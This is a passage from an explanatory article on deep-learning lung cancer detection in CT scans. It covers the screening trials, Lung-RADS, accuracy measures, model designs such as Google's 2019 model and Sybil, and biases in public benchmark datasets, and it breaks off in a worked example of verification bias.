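# Deep-learning lung cancer detection on CT scans: what retrospective accuracy shows about clinical readiness

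## What is a lung CT scan read for, and where could software help?

Deep-learning lung cancer detection uses software trained on many example scans to find or predict lung cancer on computed tomography (CT) images of the chest. CT builds a three-dimensional picture of the body from X-rays taken at many angles. Radiologists, the doctors who read these images, look for nodules, which are small rounded spots in the lung up to 3 cm across. Most nodules are harmless things such as small lymph nodes or scars from an old infection. A few are early cancers, which can look much like harmless nodules on a single scan.

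Finding those few early matters because lung cancer seldom causes symptoms until it has spread. *Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Volume CT Screening in a Randomized Trial* (de Koning, van der Aalst and colleagues, 2020) reports that lung cancer accounts for 18.4% of all cancer deaths worldwide and that about 70% of patients have advanced disease at diagnosis. Surgeons can often cure a tumour that is still small and confined to the lung, which is the case for screening people who have no symptoms. Screening programmes use scans with a reduced radiation dose, called low-dose CT (LDCT).

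Doctors had already tried screening for lung cancer with ordinary chest X-rays. X-rays do find lung cancers, but in randomised trials X-ray screening did not reduce deaths from the disease. A new way of finding cancer may also fail to reduce deaths.

### The two trials behind screening

The evidence that LDCT does better comes mainly from two large randomised trials. The US National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) enrolled 53,454 people aged 55 to 74 at 33 medical centres. All had a smoking history of at least 30 pack-years (one pack-year is a pack a day for a year) and either still smoked or had quit within the past 15 years. Half had one LDCT scan a year for three years, and the other half had chest X-rays on the same schedule. *Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Low-Dose Computed Tomographic Screening* (National Lung Screening Trial Research Team, 2011) reported 356 lung cancer deaths in the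 CT group and 443 in the X-ray group, which meant a 20% lower lung cancer death rate with CT. On those figures, doctors had to screen 320 people to prevent one death from lung cancer.

CT screening also produced many false alarms. NLST radiologists called a CT scan positive if it showed any uncalcified nodule of 4 mm or more. By that rule, 24.2% of the scans were positive, and 96.4% of the positive results did not lead to a confirmed lung cancer diagnosis. Over the three rounds, 39.1% of the people in the CT group had at least one positive scan.

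The Dutch–Belgian NELSON trial, whose main analysis covered 13,195 men, compared no screening with LDCT at the start and after 1, 3 and 5.5 years. Its radiologists measured nodules by volume instead of diameter, using semi-automated software and correcting its outlines by hand when it failed. If the volume wasn't enough to classify a scan as positive or negative, they called it indeterminate and took another scan to see how fast the nodule was growing. This happened with 9.2% of scans. Only 2.1% of scans were finally classified as positive, and 203 of those 467 positive results were cancer. After ten years, 156 of the screened men and 206 of the others had died of lung cancer, a 24% lower death rate with screening (de Koning et al.).

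It is less clear whether screened people live longer overall. The review *What is the balance of benefits and harms for lung cancer screening* reports that deaths from all causes were 6.7% lower in the CT group of the NLST, but that the difference was no longer statistically significant after 12.3 years. NELSON showed no difference. Neither result is strong evidence against screening, because people who have smoked heavily die of many other causes. De Koning and colleagues expected screening to reduce total deaths by only about 2.5%, which a trial of NELSON's size could not have detected.

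### Who gets a scan now

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) recommends a yearly LDCT for people aged 50 to 80 with at least 20 pack-years of smoking who still smoke or quit within the past 15 years (*Lung Cancer*, 2021). Most of them are not screened, so better reading of scans cannot help them. The American Cancer Society used a 2024 national survey to estimate that 12.76 million people were eligible and that 18.7% of them were up to date with screening (*Latest ACS Lung Cancer Data*, 2025). A newer figure from the American Lung Association is 24.4% (Stempniak, *Nearly 25% of eligible Americans now screened for lung cancer*, 2026). The number of eligible people is also uncertain. *Who is eligible for lung cancer screening, and where are they?* (Haynes, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) gives a modelled estimate of 26.4 million, but the other recent estimates it lists are near 14 million,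 so the survey figure seems safer.

The UK programme adds a risk assessment for people aged 55 to 74 who have smoked, and scans only those whose estimated risk is high enough.

Practice in Asia varies more, partly because many people there develop lung cancer without ever having smoked. South Korea's national programme is for heavy smokers, while Taiwan also invites people with a family history of the disease. Some people have a chest CT as part of a general health check. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pulmonary nodules*, describe a Japanese group of 7,956 people who had such checks, of whom 26.3% had nodules and 0.44% had lung cancer.

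Some weaker evidence supports wider screening of this kind. Researchers in Guangzhou, China, gave a single LDCT to almost 12,000 adults aged 40 to 74, without selecting them by risk, and compared them with a matched group. The ASCO Post's *One-Time Low-Dose CT Screening May Reduce Lung Cancer Mortality* (2026) reports that the scanned group had a 55% lower risk of dying of lung cancer over a median of seven years. That is more than twice the effect of three or four scans in the randomised trials. The Guangzhou study was not randomised, so part of the reduction may come from differences that already existed between the two groups.

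### From scan to surgery

A hypothetical patient is a 62-year-old woman who smoked a pack a day for 30 years and stopped five years ago. She holds her breath once for her first scan. The radiation dose is small (about 1.5 millisieverts in the NLST, against roughly 8 for an ordinary diagnostic chest CT), but she will receive it every year. In the NLST, 7.5% of CT scans showed a clinically significant abnormality unrelated to lung cancer, which can lead to further tests and treatment.

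A radiologist then looks through a few hundred image slices. The radiologist may overlook a cancer and wrongly reassure the patient, or report a spot that would never have troubled her. In the CT group of the NLST, 44 people were diagnosed with lung cancer after a negative scan, though some of those tumours may have been too small to see at the time.

Suppose the scan shows a solid nodule 9 mm across. US radiologists sort screening scans with Lung-RADS, a set of categories from the American College of Radiology, each of which comes with a recommended next step. For solid nodules on a first scan the scheme is roughly this:

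| Category | Finding | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No nodule, or one with clearly benign features | LDCT in 12 months |
| 2 | Under 6 mm | LDCT in 12 months |
| 3 | 6 mm to under 8 mm | LDCT in 6 months |
| 4A | 8 mm to under 15 mm | LDCT in 3 months |
| 4B | 15 mm or more | Further imaging, biopsy or both |

Hazy nodules have their own size limits, and growth since an earlier scan can raise the category. A nodule in category 3 or 4 is actionable, meaning it needs more than the next routine scan. The cut-offs are a compromise. USPSTF cites a reanalysis of the NLST in which Lung-RADS would have produced fewer false alarms than the trial's 4 mm rule but missed more cancers.

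Her 9 mm nodule falls in category 4A, so she comes back in three months. The wait causes anxiety and, if the nodule is cancer, gives it three more months to grow. It also spares many people a needle biopsy, because nodules often go away. In the later rounds of NELSON, 55% of new nodules did.

Her nodule has grown, so a doctor takes a sample, either with a needle through the chest wall or with a thin tube down the airway. Both carry a risk of bleeding or a collapsed lung. Few people with a false alarm get this far. Among 17,053 positive CT results in the NLST that turned out not to be cancer and had complete records, 457 led to an invasive procedure, which was surgery in 164 cases. Complications followed 61 of the 17,053 false alarms, and 12 were major. That rate is very low, though it is little comfort to people who had chest surgery and did not have cancer.

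If the sample shows cancer, a surgeon will probably remove part of her lung. Of the 509 NLST participants in the CT group who had cancer and underwent a surgical procedure, 165 had at least one complication and 71 had a major one. Screening can also cause harm by finding a cancer that grows so slowly that the patient would have died of something else first. This is called overdiagnosis, and neither she nor her surgeon could ever notice it. Ten years after NELSON began, the screened men had 40 more lung cancers than the unscreened men, equal to 19.7% of the cancers that screening had found. A year later the excess had fallen to 18 cases, or 8.9%, as slower-growing cancers were diagnosed in the unscreened group. The margins of error for both percentages include zero, so the extent of overdiagnosis remains uncertain.

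### Three different jobs for software

The USPSTF's judgment that screening does more good than harm depends partly on radiologists reading scans about as accurately as those in the trials did. Most of the trial sites were academic centres with long experience of lung nodules. Ordinary hospitals may have less experience, and software could help close the gap. But "lung cancer detection" loosely refers to three separate tasks.

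Detection software (CADe, for computer-aided detection) marks possible nodules for a radiologist to look at. Diagnosis software (CADx) estimates how likely a nodule is to be cancer once a person or another program has marked it. The PanCan model, also called the Brock model, is an older formula that makes the same estimate from the nodule's size, type and position, along with facts such as the patient's age and family history. Whole-scan prediction software doesn't need a marked nodule and processes the entire image to estimate the person's chance of having or developing lung cancer over the next several years.

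A good result at one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others. Detection software that found every nodule of 4 mm or more in the NLST would have a perfect detection score, but nearly all the nodules it marked would be harmless, and someone would still have to work out which ones were cancer. Diagnosis software that sorted marked nodules perfectly would not help a patient whose tumour nobody had marked. A whole-scan model might identify high-risk people partly from smoking damage in their lungs, which could help a clinic decide how soon to scan them again but would not show a surgeon where to take a biopsy.

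Ye and colleagues similarly distinguish older formulas that estimate a person's cancer risk before any scan from those that estimate the risk of a particular nodule. They warn against substituting one kind for the other, because the two were developed in populations with different rates of cancer. The same caution applies to software, however it is marketed.

### How to read the scores

Three measures recur in studies of this software, and an invented example can illustrate them all. A program scores 100 stored scans, 10 from people with lung cancer and 90 from people without it. Five of the cancer scans score higher than all 90 non-cancer scans, four score higher than 72 of them, and one scores higher than only 27.

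To act on the scores, a clinic has to pick a threshold. Suppose it flags those four cancer scans and every scan with an equal or higher score. It then catches 9 of the 10 cancers and also flags 18 healthy people. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease that the test flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease that the test clears, here 72 of 90, or 80%. If the clinic keeps the same program but raises the threshold until no healthy person is flagged, specificity rises to 100% and sensitivity drops to 50%.

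The AUC (area under the curve) does away with the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-cancer case. There are 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs in the example, and the cancer scan comes out ahead in

(5 × 90) + (4 × 72) + (1 × 27) = 765

of them, so the AUC is 765 ÷ 900 = 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. It carries no information about which threshold a clinic should use, or how many false alarms would follow. Those also depend on how common cancer is, and the example is generous there: screening found cancer in about 1 scan in 100 in both trials, where the example has 10.

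Such figures depend on how each trial counts missed cancers and positive scans. USPSTF gives a sensitivity of 93.1% and a specificity of 76.5% for the NLST, and 59% and 95.8% for NELSON. The 59% is the 203 cancers that screening found out of all 344 in the screened men over ten years. Many of the 344 appeared long after the last scan, so the figure doesn't mean that radiologists missed four cancers in ten. If only the 44 interval cancers, which were diagnosed between scans, counted as misses, sensitivity would be 203 out of 247, or 82%. NELSON's specificity was higher because it did not count an indeterminate scan as positive, even when it led to another scan.

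A retrospective study uses scans already taken, so the result cannot affect the patient's care. In a prospective study, researchers enrol people first and then observe what happens as doctors scan and treat them. The NLST was prospective, but running a program on its stored scans today is a retrospective test, however good the original trial was. Many developers have also used those scans to train their programs.

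In a retrospective test, the outcomes are already known, so researchers can score a program on thousands of cases in an afternoon, at little expense and with no risk to patients. But the test cannot show whether a radiologist would believe the result, whether the patient would return in three months, whether the biopsy would go well, or whether an earlier diagnosis would prevent a death. Chest X-ray screening found cancers but did not prevent deaths. Most published accuracy figures for lung cancer software come from stored scans, which leaves open what a high score implies for the next person scanned.

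## How does a model turn a CT scan into a cancer score?

A chest CT reaches the software as a few hundred slices, each of them a grid of numbers. Stacked in order, the slices form a volume, and each number describes one voxel, a small box of tissue. Scanners store the numbers in a code, so the program first converts them to Hounsfield units (HU), which measure how strongly tissue blocks X-rays:

HU = stored value × slope + intercept

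The scan's file contains the slope and intercept needed to convert its stored pixel values to Hounsfield units. On this scale, air is −1,000 and water is 0. Healthy lung is mostly air, so it is about −850, while a solid nodule is usually a little above 0.

### Preparing the scan

Voxels are rarely cubes. Neighbouring points within a slice may be 0.7 mm apart while the slices are 2.5 mm apart, so a round nodule would look squashed if the spacing were treated as equal. Programs correct this by resampling, or estimating the values on a new, evenly spaced grid. They also clip very high and very low values (windowing) and crop out unneeded parts of the volume.

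*Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment* (2026) prepares scans in a typical way. It uses 1 mm voxels, takes a cube 64 voxels wide around the nodule, clips the values to between −1,000 and 400 HU, and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. Soft tissue at 40 HU becomes (40 + 1,000) ÷ 1,400 = 0.74, and healthy lung becomes 0.11. Everything above 400 HU becomes 1, whether it is dense bone or a metal implant.

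Other developers prepare scans differently. The program that won the 2017 Data Science Bowl, a public contest on lung cancer prediction, clipped values at −1,200 and 600 HU. It also replaced everything outside the lungs with a constant value, as *Deep Multi-task Prediction of Lung Cancer and Cancer-free Progression* (2019) describes. Korat (2020), in *3D Neural Network for Lung Cancer Risk Prediction on CT Volumes*, used coarser voxels of 1.5 mm and had to fit the lung region into the graphics card's memory. These choices matter because no later step can recover what the preparation removes. At 1.5 mm, for example, a 4 mm nodule is less than three voxels across.

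The hypothetical patient's 9 mm nodule would fill about 380 voxels at 1 mm spacing. A volume 300 mm on each side has 27 million voxels, so the nodule would take up about one in every 70,000.

### What a 3D convolution does

Most of these programs are convolutional neural networks. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, through the volume. At each position it multiplies every weight by the voxel underneath and adds up the products. For a filter three voxels wide in each direction, the result at position (i, j, k) is

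y(i, j, k) = c + Σ w(a, b, d) × x(i + a, j + b, k + d)

where x is the volume, w holds the 27 weights, c is a constant, and a, b and d each run over −1, 0 and 1. The network then usually sets negative results to zero, a step called ReLU.

Suppose the central weight is 1, the other 26 are −1/26 each, and c is 0. In uniform lung tissue the products cancel, so the result is 0. For a single bright voxel (0.74) surrounded by lung (0.11), the result is 0.74 − 0.11 = 0.63. This filter therefore gives high values at small bright spots. In a real network, training sets the weights, and each layer has dozens or hundreds of filters. Later layers take earlier layers' results as input, so they cover more of the lung and can respond to larger patterns, such as a nodule with a spiky edge.

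The third dimension matters because a blood vessel that passes straight through a slice looks like a round spot, as a nodule does. The slices above and below show that it is a tube, but a two-dimensional filter covers only one slice.

The last layer outputs a number p between 0 and 1. During training, the program compares p with the known outcome t, which is 1 for cancer and 0 for no cancer, using a penalty called the cross-entropy loss:

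loss = −[t × ln p + (1 − t) × ln(1 − p)]

The training procedure then slightly adjusts all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over thousands of scans. Any feature of the image that correlates with the outcome can lower the loss, so the network may learn to use features that a doctor wouldn't call signs of cancer.

### Systems that find nodules first

The two-stage design follows the order in which a radiologist works. The first stage is a network called a detector. For each point on a coarse grid over the lungs, it outputs the probability that a nodule is there and the position and size of a box around it. Neighbouring points often produce boxes around the same nodule, so the program keeps the box with the highest probability and deletes those that overlap it.

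Developers usually set the detector to flag even doubtful spots, because later stages cannot recover anything it misses. The flagged candidates therefore include vessel junctions, scars and bits of rib. A second network, trained partly on the detector's mistakes, scores a small block of the scan around each candidate and removes the unlikely ones. If the detector finds 95% of cancers and this filter keeps 98% of those, only about 93% reach the classifier, so even a perfect classifier would miss the other 7%.

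The classifier estimates how likely each remaining nodule is to be cancer. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (Gaur, Vitale and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely studied classifier by Venkadesh and colleagues, which works on nodules that people have already marked. It cuts out a 50 mm wide block around each nodule. One network processes nine 2D views of the block, and another processes the block in 3D. The developers trained each network ten times on different portions of the data, and the final score is the average of all 20 results.

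The system still has to turn several nodule scores into one score for the patient. The usual rule is to take the highest. If a patient has nodules scoring 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, the patient's score is 0.30. Another rule treats the scores as independent chances of cancer:

1 − (0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.40

The second rule counts the smaller risks, but it also raises the score of anyone with many harmless nodules. Some systems limit the number of nodules in advance. *Towards radiologist-level cancer risk assessment* describes a design that keeps only five.

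Commercial systems can have many more parts. *Beyond Size and Growth* (Bodard, Baudot and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the French company Median Technologies. It outlines the lungs, then runs five detectors, each on eight altered copies of the scan, and outlines and measures every candidate. Three groups of 15 classifiers score each nodule: 3D networks, 2D networks, and decision trees that use 122 measurements of shape and texture. Another network processes the whole scan. The system has 965 million adjustable weights and takes about 25 minutes per scan, 18 of them for detection. The 3D networks supply about 92% of the combined nodule score, so the other two groups of classifiers make only a small difference to it.

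### Google's 2019 model

A nodule classifier that receives only a small block of the scan has no information about the rest of the chest. *End-to-end lung cancer screening with three-dimensional deep learning* (Ardila, Kiraly and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google model that adds this information. The model reached an AUC of 0.944 on NLST scans. It has three networks, and *Artificial Intelligence in Lung Cancer* (Nishino, 2020) explains how they fit together.

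One network learns to predict cancer from the entire CT volume. A second, the detector, picks out two suspicious regions per scan. The third, the risk model, combines features from the whole volume with features from the two regions and outputs the probability of cancer. A patient's emphysema or scarring can therefore affect the result, as well as the nodule itself.

The whole-volume network's initial filters came from a 2D network trained on ordinary photographs, according to Korat, who rebuilt this part because Google had not released its code. Developers "inflate" each 2D filter by repeating it along the third dimension and scaling down the weights. The network then starts with filters for edges and textures, which it would otherwise have to learn from a limited number of scans.

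Google's model can also use an earlier scan. The program cuts out the part of the earlier scan that corresponds to each suspicious region in the current one and gives both to the risk model, which can then respond to growth. If the patient has no earlier scan, the program fills that input with zeros. The model would therefore have to score the 62-year-old's first scan from the nodule's appearance alone, but a year later it could also use any change in the nodule, as a radiologist would.

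### Sybil

Sybil, released in 2023 by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Massachusetts General Hospital, estimates the risk of lung cancer over the next six years from one LDCT scan. It has no separate detector and needs no clinical data or radiologist's markings (Mikhael, Wohlwend and colleagues, *Sybil*). Its one-year AUC was between 0.86 and 0.94 in its three original test sets.

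A 3D convolutional network first converts the volume into a grid of features. Sybil then condenses the grid in two ways. One is max pooling, which keeps the strongest response to each feature wherever in the chest it occurs. The other is attention, which computes a weighted average. The network gives each slice a raw score u, and the weight of slice s is

weight(s) = exp(u(s)) ÷ Σ exp(u)

where the sum runs over all the slices. With three slices scoring 3, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the first slice dominates the average. Attention works in a similar way on regions within a slice.

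Radiologists contributed to Sybil's training by drawing boxes around known cancers. According to Gaur and colleagues, the model's loss has three parts. The first compares the predicted risk for each year with what happened to the patient. The other two penalise attention to the wrong lung or to areas outside the boxes. The developers trained the model five times, averaged the results, and then adjusted the scores to match observed cancer rates.

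The final layer produces the yearly risks. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Sybil*, write the rule as

risk by year i = base risk + O(1) + O(2) + … + O(i), with every O(j) ≥ 0

Each O is the extra risk that one more year adds. *VMRA-MaR* (2025) describes a breast cancer model with the same kind of layer, in which ReLU keeps these terms at or above zero. The constraint makes sense because the chance of having been diagnosed by year 4 cannot be lower than the chance by year 3.

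A public copy of Sybil on the model-sharing site Hugging Face comes with a sample scan and the expected output:

| Year | Risk by end of year | Added since the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | – |
| 2 | 4.5% | 2.3 points |
| 3 | 7.2% | 2.7 points |
| 4 | 7.9% | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 9.6% | 1.7 points |
| 6 | 13.6% | 4.0 points |

Sobieski and colleagues found that Sybil's base risk correlates almost perfectly with the later totals, so in practice the model's six numbers give little more information than a single number would. The last row does not mean that something will happen to this patient in year 6.

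Sybil's features also contain information about the participant. Gaur and colleagues note that its developers could use the model to identify a participant's sex, height, weight and smoking status from the scan.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems differ from these mainly in where the weights come from, what the networks learn from, and how many networks vote.

A foundation model is a large network that its developers train on a broad task, such as outlining every organ in a huge collection of scans, so that others can reuse it. A team that wants a cancer classifier adds a small final layer to the pretrained network and trains it on labelled cancers. This should require fewer labelled cancers than training a network from scratch, but the team still has to choose the labels and a threshold. Some systems use a foundation model only for a supporting step. *Tri-Reader* (Tushar and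 Lo, 2026) uses one called VISTA3D only to outline the lungs, so that the program can discard candidates outside them.

Many foundation models are transformers, which replace the small sliding filter with attention between all parts of the image. This takes a lot of computation in 3D. A cube 64 voxels wide has 262,144 voxels, and comparing each with every other takes about 69 billion comparisons. Dividing the cube into 512 blocks reduces this to about 262,000, but at 1 mm spacing each block is 8 mm wide, so a small nodule can fit entirely inside one. Bodard and colleagues argue that, with the medical data now available, collections of small specialised networks still do better than large general ones. Most of them work for a company that sells such a collection, though the arithmetic supports their point about computation.

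Vision-language models learn from images and text together. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe three forms in *A Narrative Review on Large AI Models in Lung Cancer Screening*. In the first, one network turns an image into a list of numbers and another does the same for text. Training makes the lists for a scan and its own report more similar, and those for mismatched scans and reports less similar. The program can then classify a nodule by checking whether its numbers are closer to those for "malignant nodule" or "benign nodule". The second form generates text from the image, such as a draft report. In the third, a single network processes image and text at once, so it can link particular words to particular regions of the image. Most of the review's examples involve chest X-rays, and CT volumes are harder to handle.

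Vision-language models are appealing because their scores might come with reasons. *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction* points out that nobody can tell which image features Sybil or the Venkadesh classifier has captured. If a model ties its score to phrases such as "irregular margin", a radiologist can dispute those descriptions. But a phrase may describe the nodule accurately and still have had little influence on the score.

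Tri-Reader combines existing open networks, two detectors and two cancer classifiers, without training a new one for each hospital. If both detectors find a candidate, the program keeps it with a confidence of 1.0. If only one does, the program averages the two classifiers' cancer scores and keeps the candidate at confidence 0.5 if the average is at least 0.20. It keeps candidates below that cutoff at confidence 0.2 if their average detection score is at least 0.20, and drops the others. The confidence values mark which rule kept a candidate and are not probabilities.

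On a test set from Duke University, Tri-Reader produced 13.0 candidates per scan, compared with 23.1 for a standard detector, and its sensitivity was slightly higher. On a Portuguese set, its sensitivity was slightly lower, within the margin of error. Agreement between its detectors is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they share a basic design and much of their training data and so are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Tushar and Lo built Tri-Reader to help people label scans for research and do not offer it as a replacement for an expert's reading.

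### Learning from rare cancers

Networks of any design have few cancers to learn from. *Improving the specificity of lung cancer screening CT using deep learning* (Ardila, Choi and colleagues, 2018) used 42,943 NLST scans from 14,863 people, of whom 620 developed confirmed cancer. A scan counted as positive only if the diagnosis came in the same screening year, so a scan taken two years before a diagnosis counted as negative, even if the tumour was already visible.

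Korat reports that 1.34% of the scans used to train Google's whole-volume network were positive. A program that always answered "no cancer" would be right on 98.66% of those scans. This class imbalance also affects training, because thousands of easy negatives each add a little to the loss and together can outweigh the few cancers.

Google used a modified penalty called focal loss. If q is the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, then

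focal loss = −(1 − q)^γ × ln q

and γ is often 2. An easy case with q = 0.95 has an ordinary loss of 0.051 and a hard one with q = 0.30 has 1.20, about 23 times as much. With focal loss the ratio is about 4,600, so hard cases drive the training. Korat tried it too and saw no improvement, probably because 34% of the 1,493 scans in that project were positive.

Choosing a set with more cancers is the other common remedy, but it distorts the scores. Suppose that a network trained with 34% cancers gives a scan a well-calibrated score of 0.50. In a population where 1.34% of scans are positive, and where the cancers and non-cancers otherwise look the same as before, the odds have to shrink to match:

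1 × (0.0134 ÷ 0.9866) ÷ (0.34 ÷ 0.66) = 0.026

A "50%" score then means a risk of about 2.6%. The ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, does not change. Developers can recalibrate the scores, but only if they know how common cancer is where the software will run.

### From a score to a yes or no

The operating threshold, the score at which a clinic acts, has to fit the scale of the particular score. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* reports a median one-year Sybil score of 0.031 for patients with lung cancer and 0.011 for those without. A threshold of 0.5 would have missed at least half of the cancers, and probably nearly all of them.

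There are several ways to set it. Bodard and colleagues use the threshold that maximises the Youden index:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

In the earlier example of 100 scans, the lower threshold had 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which gives J = 0.70. The higher threshold had 50% sensitivity and 100% specificity, which gives J = 0.50, so the lower one is better by this measure. However, J gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a point of specificity, even though few people screened have cancer and almost everyone else is healthy. With 10 cancers and 990 healthy people, J stays the same if a clinic finds one more cancer and sends 99 more healthy people for tests. Some clinics might accept that trade, but they shouldn't do so just because the formula weights the two equally.

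Gaur and colleagues instead fix specificity at 90% and report the resulting sensitivity. A third approach ties the threshold to a clinical action. In the International Lung Screening Trial, a PanCan score of 6% or more leads to another scan after three months. Such a rule is easy to explain to a patient, but it makes sense only if about 6 in 100 nodules with a score of 6% are cancerous.

Developers should fix the threshold before the final test. Choosing the best threshold after seeing the test results makes the software look more accurate than it would be in a clinic, which has to choose a threshold before it knows who has cancer. Tushar and Lo chose their two thresholds, both 0.20, on separate validation data.

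### What a radiologist can check

Suppose the software gives the 62-year-old woman a score above the threshold. If it draws a box around her 9 mm nodule with a score beside it, the radiologist can check whether the box contains a nodule or a vessel, whether the measured diameter is right, and whether the same spot was there last year. If the software has scored a scar, the radiologist can overrule it. A single score for the whole patient doesn't allow these checks by itself. Google's model gives one cancer score per patient, but it also outputs the locations of suspicious regions.

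Nodule-level output can also help when the score is wrong. Bodard and colleagues examined 19 malignant nodules under 10 mm and found that four scored below the study's threshold. Three of the four touched the lining of the lung, where radiologists often assume nodules are benign. The system detected these nodules but underestimated their risk. A radiologist with the full list of findings could still notice one of them, whereas only a negative result for the patient would give no reason to look again.

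A nodule's score may depend partly on the rest of the scan. The Median system, for example, adjusts every nodule score in its final steps according to the result for the whole scan. A radiologist can verify the nodule's location and size, but not how much of its score came from elsewhere in the chest.

With a whole-scan model, researchers have to work out each nodule's contribution to the score afterwards. Sobieski and colleagues did this for Sybil by editing scans. They used a generative model to replace nodules with artificial healthy tissue, then ran Sybil on every combination of kept and removed nodules. Two radiologists trying to tell the artificial tissue from real tissue were right 57% of the time, which is consistent with guessing. The researchers also inserted nodules from other patients at chosen places and measured the change in Sybil's score.

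The results were mostly reassuring. Sybil's raw score was close to the sum of a background value for the patient, a contribution from each nodule, and a correction for each pair of nodules. Malignant nodules often raised the score more than benign ones. But image artefacts with no clinical meaning also strongly affected the score, and a nodule's effect depended on its location in the lung. A radiologist who saw only the patient's score could not recognise either error.

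## What do the benchmark datasets measure?

Researchers measure a model's accuracy by comparing its output with a reference standard, which is the evidence they accept as the correct answer for each scan. This may be a biopsy, several years without a cancer diagnosis, or only the opinion of the radiologists who labelled the scans. Gathering such evidence is slow and expensive, so many groups test their models on the same few public datasets.

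### The main public datasets

| Dataset | Size | Source | Dates | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDC-IDRI | 1,018 scans of 1,010 patients | Seven academic centres | Before 2011 | Opinions of four radiologists |
| LUNA16 | 888 scans with 1,186 nodules | LIDC-IDRI | Before 2011 | Agreement of at least three of the four |
| Data Science Bowl | 2,101 patients | Low-dose scans of people at high risk | – | Lung cancer diagnosis within a year |
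| NLST | 73,116 scans of 26,254 people | US screening trial | Enrolment 2002–2004 | Diagnoses up to the end of 2009 |
| Duke | 1,613 scans with 2,487 nodules | Screening in one US health system | 2015–2021 | Tissue diagnosis and follow-up |
| LUNA25, public part | 4,069 scans with 6,163 nodules | NLST | Enrolment 2002–2004 | Tissue diagnosis and follow-up |
| LUNA25, hidden test | 463 scans with 468 nodules | Three European screening trials | 2004–2018 | Outcomes in the trials |

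Many of these figures come from a comparison by Topalis, Lemaréchal and colleagues (2026), in *LUCQUE*, which introduces a newer screening dataset from Québec.

Eight medical imaging companies worked with the seven centres on LIDC-IDRI, according to The Cancer Imaging Archive, the public repository that hosts it. Many LIDC-IDRI scans come from routine hospital care, so the patients are not a typical screening group. LUNA16 (Lung Nodule Analysis 2016), a nodule-detection contest, reused part of LIDC-IDRI.

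In the 2017 Data Science Bowl, run on the contest site Kaggle, contestants instead had to predict which patients would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. They had 1,397 labelled patients to learn from and could check their progress on 198 others, but the organisers ranked them on a further 506.

The NLST dataset is by far the largest, but its standard release does not give the nodules' exact positions, so anyone testing a detector on it has to add them. Sybil's developers have published the positions they added for more than 1,100 nodules.

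Tushar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AI in Lung Health*, describe how the Duke dataset was labelled. Software marked the nodules first, a medical student checked the marks, and chest radiologists reviewed some of them. This saves a lot of expert time. But any nodule that both the software and the people checking it overlooked is missing from the reference labels, which favours other programs that tend to miss the same nodules.

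### Opinions and diagnoses

The four LIDC-IDRI radiologists first marked each scan alone, then saw one another's anonymized marks and could revise their own. They did not have to agree. Setio, Traverso and colleagues (2016) report in *Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules* that at least one radiologist marked 2,290 nodules of 3 mm or more in the 888 LUNA16 scans, but all four marked only 777 of them.

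The radiologists also rated how likely each nodule was to be cancer, from 1 (highly unlikely) to 5 (highly suspicious). *Use of fractals in determining the malignancy degree of lung nodules* examined 100 of the patients, with one nodule each, and found that 46 of the nodules were rated 3 ("indeterminate"), the most common rating. Researchers who exclude nodules rated 3 therefore remove many of those for which a doctor would most want help.

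A model tested on these ratings is scored on how closely it agrees with radiologists. If all four gave a nodule a 5 but it was really a scar, a model that correctly gave it a low score would be marked wrong. No model can outperform radiologists on such a test, because their opinions define the right answers.

Tushar and colleagues report that only 67 LUNA16 lesions have an actual diagnosis. They trained a nodule classifier on the Duke data. Its AUC was 0.90 on 677 LUNA16 nodules labeled by radiologists' suspicions, but 0.71 on Duke nodules with known outcomes. A model normally does better on data from the hospital that supplied its training data, so this is good evidence that the labels based on suspicion made the test easier. The size of the gap is uncertain, though, because the nodules in the two sets differ in other ways and the Duke test set included only 18 patients with cancer.

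Radiologists' opinions are a reasonable standard for some purposes. *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) uses the LIDC-IDRI ratings to train a network to describe features such as spiky edges, and takes its cancer labels from other datasets. Radiologists can tell from a scan whether a nodule's edge looks spiky, but often not whether the nodule is cancer.

Newer datasets still depend partly on radiologists' opinions. In the Québec dataset, one radiologist with four years' experience marked the nodules and found no nodules or cysts in 872 of the 1,678 scans. The screening programme's radiologists, who read the scans first, had put only 83 of them in Lung-RADS category 1, which is for scans with no nodule or a clearly benign one. Nodules under 3 mm may explain part of the difference, because the later reader did not have to look for them. The dataset does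 not yet include diagnoses, so researchers can use it to test whether software finds and measures nodules as a radiologist does, but not whether the software can identify cancer.

### Nodules that nobody biopsied

A tissue sample gives the most certain label, but doctors take one from only a minority of nodules. Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Performance of lung cancer prediction models* that 95% of indeterminate nodules are benign. Guidelines therefore advise doctors to estimate the risk before they order a biopsy. A study limited to biopsied nodules leaves out most of the ones that looked harmless, and the resulting error in its accuracy figures is called verification bias.

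An invented example shows how large it can be. Software assesses 1,000 nodules, 50 of which are cancer. Doctors tend to worry about the same nodules the software flags, so they biopsy 80% of the flagged nodules and 10% of the others.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Flagged and biopsied | Cleared and biopsied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 40 | 10 | 32 | 1 |
| No cancer | 100 | 850 | 80 | 85 |

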